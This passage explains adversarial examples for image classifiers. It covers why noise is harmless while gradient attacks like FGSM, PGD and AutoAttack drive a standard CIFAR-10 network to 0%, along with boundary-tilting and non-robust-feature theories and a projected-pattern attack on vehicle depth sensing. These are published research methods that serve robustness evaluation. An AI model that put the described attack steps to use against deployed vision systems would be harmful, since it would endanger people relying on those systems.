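"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests two other explanations. The first is that the errors come from quirks of individual networks, which averaging many networks should remove. However, an average of twelve maxout networks still had a 91.1% error rate on examples designed for the whole group. The second is that networks are vulnerable because they learn only to predict labels. A model trained to represent the images as well as their labels had a 0.88% error rate on clean digits but 97.5% under attack.

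### Why random noise does so little

The factor of $\sqrt{3072}$ in the worked example is a case of the theorem that Fawzi and Fawzi proved for linear classifiers. To test how closely the theorem holds, they scaled images to unit length, trained linear support vector machines, and compared the average minimal perturbation with the largest random noise that changed the label in at most 1% of trials.

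| Task | Minimal perturbation | Tolerated noise | Ratio | $\sqrt{d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 4s and 5s | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 airplanes and automobiles | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 | 55 |

The ratios are smaller than $\sqrt{d}$ because of the 1% limit. A random unit vector's component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and it exceeds 2.33 standard deviations for 1% of random vectors. Dividing the two values of $\sqrt{d}$, 28 and 55.4, by 2.33 gives 12.0 and 23.8, almost exactly the measured ratios.

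Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat. They measured curvature by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point, with a smaller ball indicating a sharper bend. If the curvature is low enough relative to the minimal perturbation, random noise again has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as that perturbation. They also considered an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation within $m$ randomly chosen dimensions. This attacker needs about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the minimal perturbation, or about ten times as much when confined to 1% of the dimensions.

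They tested the second prediction on four standard convolutional networks: LeNet on MNIST, LeNet on CIFAR-10, and two VGG networks on ImageNet. The average distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction for every $m$ from the full dimension down to a hundredth of it. For a photograph with 150,528 values, $\sqrt{d}$ is 388, which is why noise must be plainly visible to fool an ImageNet network, even when an invisible perturbation can fool the same network.

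These measurements are good evidence that decision boundaries near photographs are almost flat in most directions. They are weaker evidence that the network itself is linear, because its scores could change nonlinearly between a photograph and a flat boundary. The $\sqrt{d}$ factor also gives only the ratio of the noise distance to the adversarial distance, so it explains why noise is harmless by comparison but not why the adversarial distance is so short.

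The same geometry limits what a network can learn from noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ added at random to each pixel, and its error under FGSM was still 86.2%. Training on FGSM examples helped far more. Random noise has, on average, no component along the attack direction, so it rarely produces a difficult example.

### Does a larger input make a model more fragile?

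Tanay and Griffin object that the shift $\varepsilon m n$ means little by itself. If a larger image has the same distribution of pixel values and weights, the original score $w \cdot x$ also grows in proportion to $n$, so the shift remains the same fraction of it. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 by interpolation, added a little noise, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate. An attacker needed an L2 distance of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones to make the classifiers misclassify 99% of the digits. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

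By contrast, larger noise pictures in the worked example are easier to attack, because their scores spread in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ while the attack's shift grows in proportion to $n$. Interpolation adds pixels that nearly copy their neighbours, which lets the useful signal grow as fast as the attack. Photographs taken at a higher resolution probably fall in between. The effect of size is provable for networks with random initial weights. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows that the L1 norm of the gradient grows as $\sqrt{d}$ in many standard architectures, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step fools such networks.

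Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class puts almost no weight on the left half and uniform weight on the right. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which anyone would notice. Because the input has 10,000 dimensions and the model is linear, the example refutes the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient" to cause adversarial examples. It is compatible with their more cautious statement that a linear model can have them.

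### Boundary tilting

Something besides linearity and dimension must therefore bring the boundary close to the images. Tanay and Griffin propose that the boundary tilts. Photographs vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. If all the training images lie on a flat sheet, a boundary that crosses the sheet at right angles can tilt until it is almost parallel to the sheet, while still crossing it along the same line. The classifier still gives every image the same label, but the boundary now passes just above or below the images, so a small step off the sheet is enough to cross it.

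Tilting a boundary by an angle $\theta$ from the upright position multiplies each image's distance to it by $\cos\theta$. At 81 degrees the distance is 16% of what it was, and at 89 degrees it is under 2%. Real data varies slightly in the tilting direction, so tilting changes how a few images are classified. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variance in the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images, so the two classifiers have nearly the same test accuracy.

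They suggest that overfitting causes the tilt, because directions in which the data vary little are useful for separating the last few difficult training images. On the MNIST 3s and 7s, they varied the regularisation of a linear support vector machine and measured the angle between its weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. With the strongest regularisation, the angle was about 4 degrees. With weak regularisation, it reached 83 degrees, the adversarial digits came much closer to the originals, and the perturbations began to look like random noise. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

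Regularisation did not always prevent this. After the researchers rescaled the data so that every direction had equal variance, a regularised linear classifier still had a test error of only 1.5%, but a perturbation of about $10^{-18}$ could change its output. The rescaling had magnified directions that contained almost nothing but numerical error.

Boundary tilting explains how an accurate linear classifier can have either strong or weak adversarial examples, which linearity alone does not. There is less evidence for deep networks, where Tanay and Griffin hypothesize that overfitting produces a curved equivalent of tilting, based mainly on the similar, noise-like look of the perturbations. *The dimpled Manifold Model* points out that their mathematical analysis covers only the linear case. Tanay and Griffin's account is also partly compatible with the linear explanation, because a tilted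 flat boundary is still linear and FGSM would find a direction that crosses it.

### How straight is a network along the attack?

*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) supports near-linearity with plots of a CIFAR-10 network's classifications around randomly chosen images, in which the decision boundaries look roughly straight. Each plot covers one gradient direction and one random direction, so it shows only a two-dimensional slice of a 3,072-dimensional space. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) found that the linearity hypothesis worked better in a weaker form, in which a network acts linearly only at the positions of an object it has recognised. This version predicted changes in AlexNet's scores with much less error than the assumption that the network is always linear.

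In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method that finds every point where a straight line crosses from one linear piece of a ReLU network to the next. They drew a line from each test image to its FGSM version and another of the same size in a random direction. The attack line crossed many pieces, although it would have stayed on one if the linear explanation were literally true. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as the random line. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so the attack line did not always cross more pieces than the random one.

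Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the linear explanation does not need exact linearity, since a thousand linear pieces with nearly the same slope would support it as well as a single piece. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the attack line, and found an average error of more than 250%. They conclude that the explanation's core assumption is false.

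That is a serious problem for the claim that networks are nearly linear around an image. It is a smaller problem for the explanation of why FGSM works because, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, the step only needs a positive dot product with the gradient. If the gradient gains a new component along the way that is two and a half times as long as the original gradient, but at right angles to the attack, the error is 250% when measured by length. The loss still rises along the attack line at the same rate.

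Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, argue that networks are nearly linear at what they call the mesoscopic scale, the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. They moved from each test image to the edge of the usual perturbation budget in 100 steps. The gradient hardly changed in random directions but changed more in the attack direction, where small changes at each step accumulated. Even so, in the examples they plotted, the class scores stayed close to a straight-line prediction. Their attack therefore estimates the distance to each class as if the network were linear, then concentrates on the classes that seem nearest. It broke every image that AutoAttack broke, and on most models a few more.

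However, these networks had all been trained to be robust, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found that such networks can have up to five times fewer linear pieces along a line than standard ones. Their results are therefore weak evidence about standard networks. Melamed and colleagues accept that standard classifiers are not entirely linear at this scale, because attacks with many steps succeed more often than attacks with one.

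The more robust networks are also the more linear ones, which is awkward for the linear explanation. A possible answer is that the damage, $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, depends on how steep the loss is. A loss can be nearly linear without being steep, and a network with such a loss would be both linear and robust. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* supports this with experiments in which vulnerability rose and fell with the average gradient size. On this account, standard networks are fragile because their loss is steep, and near-linearity mainly explains why a single step is often enough to exploit that steepness.

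### What deep networks could represent

Goodfellow and colleagues blame linearity for the vulnerability, but they call it "somewhat misguided" to criticise deep networks in particular for it. Unlike a linear model, a network with one large enough hidden layer can stay constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs, because it can approximate any reasonable function as closely as one likes. This does not guarantee that training will find a robust function, and they observe that ordinary training does not require one. Of the three readings of "weakly robust", theirs is the one that attributes the weakness to training.

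For linear models, by contrast, there is a proof that the form of the model causes the vulnerability. Fawzi and Fawzi illustrate it with small images of either a vertical or a horizontal line, where the images with vertical lines are very slightly brighter. A linear classifier cannot detect orientation, so it relies on total brightness. It gets every image right, but a tiny change in brightness fools it. A quadratic classifier also gets every image right, but it can multiply pairs of pixels and uses this to detect the orientation. With four pixels and a brightness difference of 0.05 either way, the smallest perturbation that fools the linear classifier is 0.1, compared with 0.71 for the quadratic one.

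Fawzi and Fawzi also prove that if two classes are equally common, the average minimal perturbation of an error-free linear classifier cannot exceed half the distance between the classes' average images. For the airplanes and automobiles, this limit is 0.06, whereas the nearest training photograph of the other class is 0.39 away on average. They infer that classifiers too inflexible for the task are fragile. But more flexible classifiers have also been fragile in practice. VGG-16 and VGG-19, with 16 and 19 layers, both had average minimal perturbations of about 0.3% of the length of the image vector.

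## A standard CIFAR-10 classifier that falls from 95% to 0%

RobustBench ranks 99 CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy under attack at the usual budget of 8/255. The lowest-ranked is a WideResNet-28-10 that nobody tried to make robust. It is a residual network, meaning a convolutional network in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, and it has 28 layers and ten times the basic number of channels. It labels 94.78% of test photographs correctly when they are unaltered and 0.0% under attack. Only two of the other 98 entries do better on unaltered photographs, and both combine several networks.

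The 0% figure depends on the attacks as well as the network. A very similar network labelled a third of the test photographs correctly under one attack and almost none under another.

### One step or twenty

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original photograph, and moves every colour value by the full budget. PGD takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

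Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any value outside the allowed region to the nearest allowed value. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the region and took steps of 2 within a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255.

Suppose a colour value is 100 and the attack may move it anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive for three steps, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which $\Pi$ cuts back to 108. By now the other 3,071 values have moved too, so the gradient for this one may have turned negative. If it has, the next step moves the value back to 106, a correction FGSM cannot make because it takes only one step.

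Mądry and colleagues tried these attacks on two residual networks trained only on unaltered photographs. The second has layers ten times as wide as the first, so it closely resembles the RobustBench network.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | FGSM after a small random change | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

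Testing the wide network with FGSM alone would have given a robust accuracy of 32.7%, compared with 3.5% under PGD. This gap is another sign that standard networks are not linear across the whole of the usual budget. Mądry and colleagues found that at smaller budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to produce examples close to those that PGD finds.

The wide network seems slightly more robust than the narrow one, but a transfer experiment casts doubt on this. Mądry and colleagues computed adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another that had started from different random weights.

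| Attack computed on | Wide network's accuracy under FGSM | Wide network's accuracy under 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 32.7% | 4.1% |
| A separately trained wide network | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| A narrow network | 34.9% | 10.9% |

Examples computed on the separately trained copy lowered the target's accuracy more than examples computed with the target's own weights. Knowing the weights should only help an attacker, so this pattern suggests that the white-box attack missed something, as Croce and colleagues note, following Carlini and colleagues. Unless the copies differ greatly in robustness, the remaining 4.1% reflects the attack's failure rather than the network's robustness.

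### A hundred thousand starts per image

An attack that climbs the gradient stops at a local maximum, where every small step lowers the loss, even if the loss is higher elsewhere in the region. A network's loss has many local maxima, so a PGD run could fail just because of where it started. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising.

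For each image, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without extreme outliers. This was true of standard networks and of adversarially trained ones, although the losses were much higher on the standard networks. The runs had not all found the same picture, however. Their end points lay about as far apart as two random points in the region. For a CIFAR-10 photograph at 8/255, that distance is about

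$$\sqrt{3072 \times \frac{(16/255)^2}{6}} \approx 1.42,$$

while no allowed picture is more than 1.74 from the original. Along the line between two end points the loss dipped, but it stayed well above its value at a random point. A single photograph is therefore surrounded by a great many distinct adversarial examples with nearly equal losses.

Some of the perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, so an attacker following that gradient would have started in the wrong direction. Larger perturbations were less similar to the original gradient. This agrees with what Sotoudeh and Thakur later measured along the FGSM line.

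Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does, and their experiment supports this for the loss they used. But the purpose of raising the loss is to change the label. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that the usual loss can be a poor objective for this.

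### Why cross-entropy can stall an attack

Write $z_i$ for the network's score for class $i$ and $p_i$ for the corresponding probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

If the network gives the correct class $y$ a probability very close to 1, then $p_y - 1$ and all the other $p_i$ are close to 0, and the gradient almost vanishes. Biggio and colleagues encountered the same problem with small neural networks in 2013.

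Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" is another name for the scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The denominator of the DLR loss is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 12 and the next two score 9 and 4, the loss is $-3/8 = -0.375$. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the label nor the DLR loss, but the probability of the runner-up falls to about $e^{-300}$, or $10^{-130}$. This is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use, so the computer rounds it to zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

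PGD's other weakness is its fixed step size. With large steps it explores the region but overshoots, and with small steps it may get stuck early. Croce and Hein compared fixed and automatically adjusted step sizes on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. The best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with DLR loss. Adjusting the step size automatically lowered these figures to 54.00% and 48.53%. Changing the loss therefore had a larger effect on these networks than adjusting the step size.

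### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so an evaluator has nothing to tune. The first, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, takes 100 steps and starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed region. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous move. The attack checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved then.

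The second attack is Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, which aims at one wrong class at a time. It tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that bring the network's class scores closer to a misclassification, for up to 5,000 queries.

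Each attack runs only on the photographs where the previous ones failed. Using different kinds of attack helps because they fail on different networks. In Croce and Hein's tests, one defended network had 89.48% accuracy against the first attack and 0.00% against the second. On another, FAB never succeeded, but Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. For 48 of 49 defended models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

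RobustBench turned this into a common test. Croce and colleagues fix the budgets, run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves, and list a lower figure if anyone finds a stronger attack. They accept only models that in general have non-zero gradients with respect to their input, give the same output every time for the same input, and do not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Models that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust.

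AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added this check after one model's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they restarted Square Attack 30 times.

An ordinary WideResNet meets all three conditions for entry, so its design should not have hindered the attacks. Even if it had, the network's true robust accuracy could not be lower than the measured 0.0%. The concern that weak attacks overstate robustness therefore applies only to the 98 networks ranked above it.

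### Most of the fall comes before 3/255

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how quickly a standard network fails as the perturbation budget grows. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then attacked it with 100 steps of PGD towards a chosen wrong label, with each step a tenth of the budget.

| Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
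| No attack | 94.1% |
| 1/255 | 66.5% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% |

A change of one step out of 255 was enough to make the network misclassify more than a quarter of the test photographs. Nearly two thirds of the photographs were classified correctly at one step but misclassified by three. The usual budget of 8/255 is thus far larger than an attacker needs against such a network, which would be vulnerable even if that budget were unrealistically strong. Accuracy stayed at 0.7% when the budget rose from 5/255 to 8/255, which suggests that the attack failed on the last few photographs because of its own limitations.

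Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that evaluators should always report the whole curve of accuracy against budget. They use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation of each photograph that causes a misclassification, so one distance per photograph gives the entire curve. No single attack finds the smallest perturbation every time, so they run several and take the shortest distance found for each photograph.

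Running the full pool of attacks takes a lot of computation, which Scionis and colleagues measure in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one. They use a greedy procedure to divide a fixed number of queries among the attacks. At each stage, it makes the addition that moves the curve furthest toward the full pool's result per extra query. They built the combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, covering CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

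With 12,000 queries per photograph, the new combination came closer than AutoAttack to the full pool's L∞ curve on 10 of the 13 models. But at the leaderboard's L∞ budgets, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, by an average of 0.2 percentage points. In L2, the new combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models and was 1.5 points stronger on average. Two differently designed sets of attacks therefore give very similar estimates of L∞ robustness, which is good evidence for the leaderboard's L∞ figures on models of this kind. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it is less reliable for models whose gradients are masked.

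The ranking of defended models also depends on the attack budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. The choice of budget matters less for a standard network, because its accuracy under L∞ attack is almost zero at less than half the usual budget.

A model that fails under one norm can still resist attacks under another. Two of the CIFAR-10 models resisted changes to a small number of pixels, however large each change, and one ranked first of the 20 under that kind of attack. But both had 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 in L∞. AutoAttack needed fewer than 200 queries per photograph to establish this, about as many as its first attack alone uses.

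### Transformers and CLIP

All the standard networks so far in this section are residual networks, so their design might be the cause of the vulnerability. The main alternative is the vision transformer. A convolutional network, such as these residual networks, slides small filters across the picture, so its early layers combine information only from small neighbourhoods. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and uses self-attention to combine information from all of them at every layer.

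Early studies suggested that transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks (CNNs). *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) argues that those comparisons were unfair, because the two kinds of network differed in training data, size and training methods. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), the 2021 experiments compared a small transformer, DeiT-S, with a ResNet-50 of similar capacity, and trained both with the same optimiser and the same schedule of data augmentation (random alterations such as crops and flips). The transformer was then no more robust than the ResNet-50, either to small perturbations of the whole picture or to attacks that alter one patch.

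The transformer still had an advantage on unusual photographs that nobody had attacked, such as corrupted or stylised ImageNet pictures, and the 2021 paper credits this to self-attention. So architecture can affect robustness to unusual images without protecting against an attacker. The convolutional network matched the transformer under attack once it was trained with the transformer's methods, which suggests that the earlier gap came from training.

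The 2021 study also includes adversarial training, so its conclusion is not only about standard networks. For standard training, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Mo and colleagues, in which transformers did not necessarily do better than convolutional networks under attack. Equal accuracy at a budget as large as 8/255 would be weak evidence that the two designs are equally fragile, because both would probably score close to zero.

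The attacks on AlexNet and GoogLeNet showed that standard ImageNet networks are fragile too. Like the CIFAR-10 networks, both learned from a fixed list of classes. CLIP provides a test of a different kind, because it learned from pictures paired with text. One network, $f$, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another, $g$, does the same for a piece of text. To classify a picture $x$, a user writes a caption $t$ for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the caption with the highest similarity,

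$$s(x,t) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t)\|}.$$

An attacker can use the gradient of this similarity with respect to the pixels to raise it for a wrong caption, just as PGD raises a loss. Salvatore and colleagues cite 2021 work by Fort that found CLIP vulnerable to adversarial examples. This vulnerability is evidence that training on fixed class labels is not the sole cause of adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues also note that photographs typically score only about 0.3 with vague matching captions, while white noise scores about 0.25 with the same captions. This narrow gap alone does not show how far the pixels must move, since that depends on how quickly $f$ changes.

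### Does 0% matter outside the laboratory?

The same WideResNet-28-10 scores 73.46% on a second RobustBench leaderboard, which averages accuracy over common image corruptions at several levels of severity. The corruptions imitate changes that happen naturally. They are plainly visible, unlike the perturbations that bring the network to 0%. The perturbations are so much more damaging because an attacker selects the worst one for each photograph. Someone sorting holiday pictures faces no attacker, so the useful numbers for them are 73.46% and the network's 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images.

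Critics also doubt that 0% is informative even where attackers exist. Gilmer and colleagues in 2018, and Apruzzese and colleagues later, objected that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes within a small norm and seldom compute gradients. For example, someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, recolour it or use a different picture. They don't have to keep each pixel value within 8 steps of some original, and they are unlikely to have the filter's weights.

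Croce and colleagues accept part of this. They call robustness to small-norm perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in use. Carlini and colleagues defend norm budgets on the grounds that a model which fails a narrow test will fail a broader one, which is compatible with that position. The critics' argument, however, casts doubt on whether such robustness is always necessary. If nobody can alter the pixel values that reach a system, or if easier tricks always work, improving the 0% may only protect against an attack that nobody would use.

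An attacker does not need the target's gradients. In Mądry and colleagues' transfer experiment, adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the wide network reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, and examples from the narrower network reduced it to 10.9%. Square Attack needs neither the target's weights nor a copy. Croce and Hein found that it alone cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 87.14% to 53.10%, while all four of the attacks they used together cut it to 44.04%. Square Attack could therefore produce about four fifths of the total drop without using gradients.

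Both methods still have requirements that a real attacker may not meet. The copies in the transfer experiment were trained on the same photographs as the target and had a similar design, which Mądry and colleagues consider probably the worst case for the defender. Square Attack needs the class scores and up to 5,000 tries per picture, and an online service could withhold the scores or limit the tries. Both methods also require the attacker to control the exact pixel values the network receives.

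Physical attacks remove that last requirement. The attacker changes an object or the light falling on it, and the system's own camera takes the altered picture. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then estimated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team used a real vehicle and sensors as well as simulations, and found that a small, well-placed pattern could be enough. The announcement gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often the attack works.

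The case is good evidence that attacks on machine vision are not confined to image files. It answers critics of small-norm budgets less well, because the pattern was plainly visible and the target was a depth estimate, not a class label. Stereo systems estimate depth by matching each point in one camera's picture with the same point in the other's, and a repeated pattern creates several plausible matches. The stripes of a fence can cause the same error without an attacker. Rampazzi's team found the weakness in both AI models and traditional depth algorithms, so ordinary neural-network training cannot be its only cause.

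## Training on deliberately mislabelled images

An attack that changes a network's answer from "cat" to "deer" doesn't show why the answer changed. The cause may be a quirk of that network's training, or a faint pattern that real photographs of deer also contain. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested for such patterns by training networks on adversarial examples. Almost every label in the training set looked wrong to a person, but the networks still classified many ordinary photographs correctly.

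### Useful features and fragile ones

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They rescale the numbers to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0.$$

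It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a $\rho$ clearly above zero but does not meet the robustness condition for any $\gamma \ge 0$.

The tiny last entry in Prach and Lampert's construction is an example. If that entry is 0.01 times the label, dividing it by 0.01 gives a feature that equals the label on every input, so its usefulness is 1. An attacker who can move each entry by 0.03 can change the feature by 3, reducing its agreement with the label from 1 to −2.

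Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because relying on either kind lowers the average loss. Sometimes the most accurate classifier gives more weight to a non-robust feature. Suppose each image consists of two independent, normally distributed values. The strong value averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The faint value averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each value by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a classifier that uses the strong value alone. But the average image in each class is only 0.125 from its decision boundary, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses the strong value alone.

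Tanay and Griffin described the same tilted boundary but attributed it to overfitting, whereas here the tilt improves accuracy on new images. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed classes, adversarial training with a small budget acts as if every value varied more than it does, which reduces the weight on low-variance values most.

### The experiment step by step

Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training photograph, they picked a target class and used 100 steps of PGD on this network to alter the photograph towards that class, keeping the L2 norm of the change within 0.5. They labelled the altered photograph as the target class. Then they trained a new network from scratch on the altered photographs alone and tested it on ordinary test photographs with their true labels.

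They chose the targets in two ways. Random relabelling draws the target at random from all the classes. Fixed relabelling gives every image the label of the next class in the list, so all the cats become "deer" and all the dogs become "frog". They also ran both versions with an L2 budget of 3 on a restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
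|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the restricted ImageNet.

The 43.7% is lower than the 63.3% but more impressive. Under random relabelling, a photograph's visible content is almost unrelated to its label, whereas fixed relabelling consistently pairs that content with the same wrong label. A network that learned from shapes would therefore call an ordinary cat a "deer". The new network made this kind of mistake on only 16.2% of test photographs.

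A control experiment shows that the perturbations were responsible. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the fixed relabelling but computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, whose answers seldom change under such small perturbations. A network trained on the resulting photographs gave the true label for 5.8% of the test set and the shifted label for 65.5%. So the new networks learn from visible content when the perturbations are not a better guide to the label.

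*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains why this points to real patterns. Suppose the first network relied on a quirk that doesn't help to classify ordinary photographs. The attack would exploit the quirk, and the new network would learn it from the altered photographs. The new network would then do no better than chance on the ordinary photographs in the test set. It did much better, so at least some of the perturbations must contain patterns that also help to identify ordinary members of the target class.

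### Why the examples would transfer

If fragile patterns are in the data, separately trained networks can learn the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses such a pattern will fool them all. This would explain why, in 2013, some adversarial digits made for a network trained on one half of the data also fooled networks trained on the other half.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-relabelling photographs made with the ResNet-50. The architectures that then scored highest on the ordinary test set were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often when they were given standard training instead. This result fits the prediction, though five architectures is a small sample.

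### Removing the fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to build a "robustified" training set without non-robust features. They began with an adversarially trained network and used $g(x)$, the list of numbers in its last layer before the class scores, as its description of an image $x$. For each training photograph $x$ they took an unrelated photograph as a starting point and changed its pixels by gradient descent to solve

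$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

The result, $x_r$, keeps the label of $x$ and should contain the features that the robust network uses to recognise $x$. Its other features come from the unrelated starting photograph, so they should not predict the label. As a control, the researchers made a second set in the same way with a standard network's $g$. They trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way.

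| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, set made with the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.49% to 48.20%. This contradicts any theory that a common architecture or ordinary gradient descent makes networks equally fragile whatever the data. The gain was still much smaller than that from adversarial training. Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between robustified and ordinary photographs. At the smaller budget, a network trained on robustified images had an accuracy of 77.33% on its training images, 62.49% on unseen robustified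 images and 48.27% on the ordinary test set.

### Leaks, bugs and copies

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies, in August 2019. One concern was that robust features might leak into the perturbations. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. If the images are relabelled at random, the feature is initially unrelated to the assigned labels. The attack then shifts it towards the value typical of each image's assigned label, which creates a weak correlation that a new network could learn.

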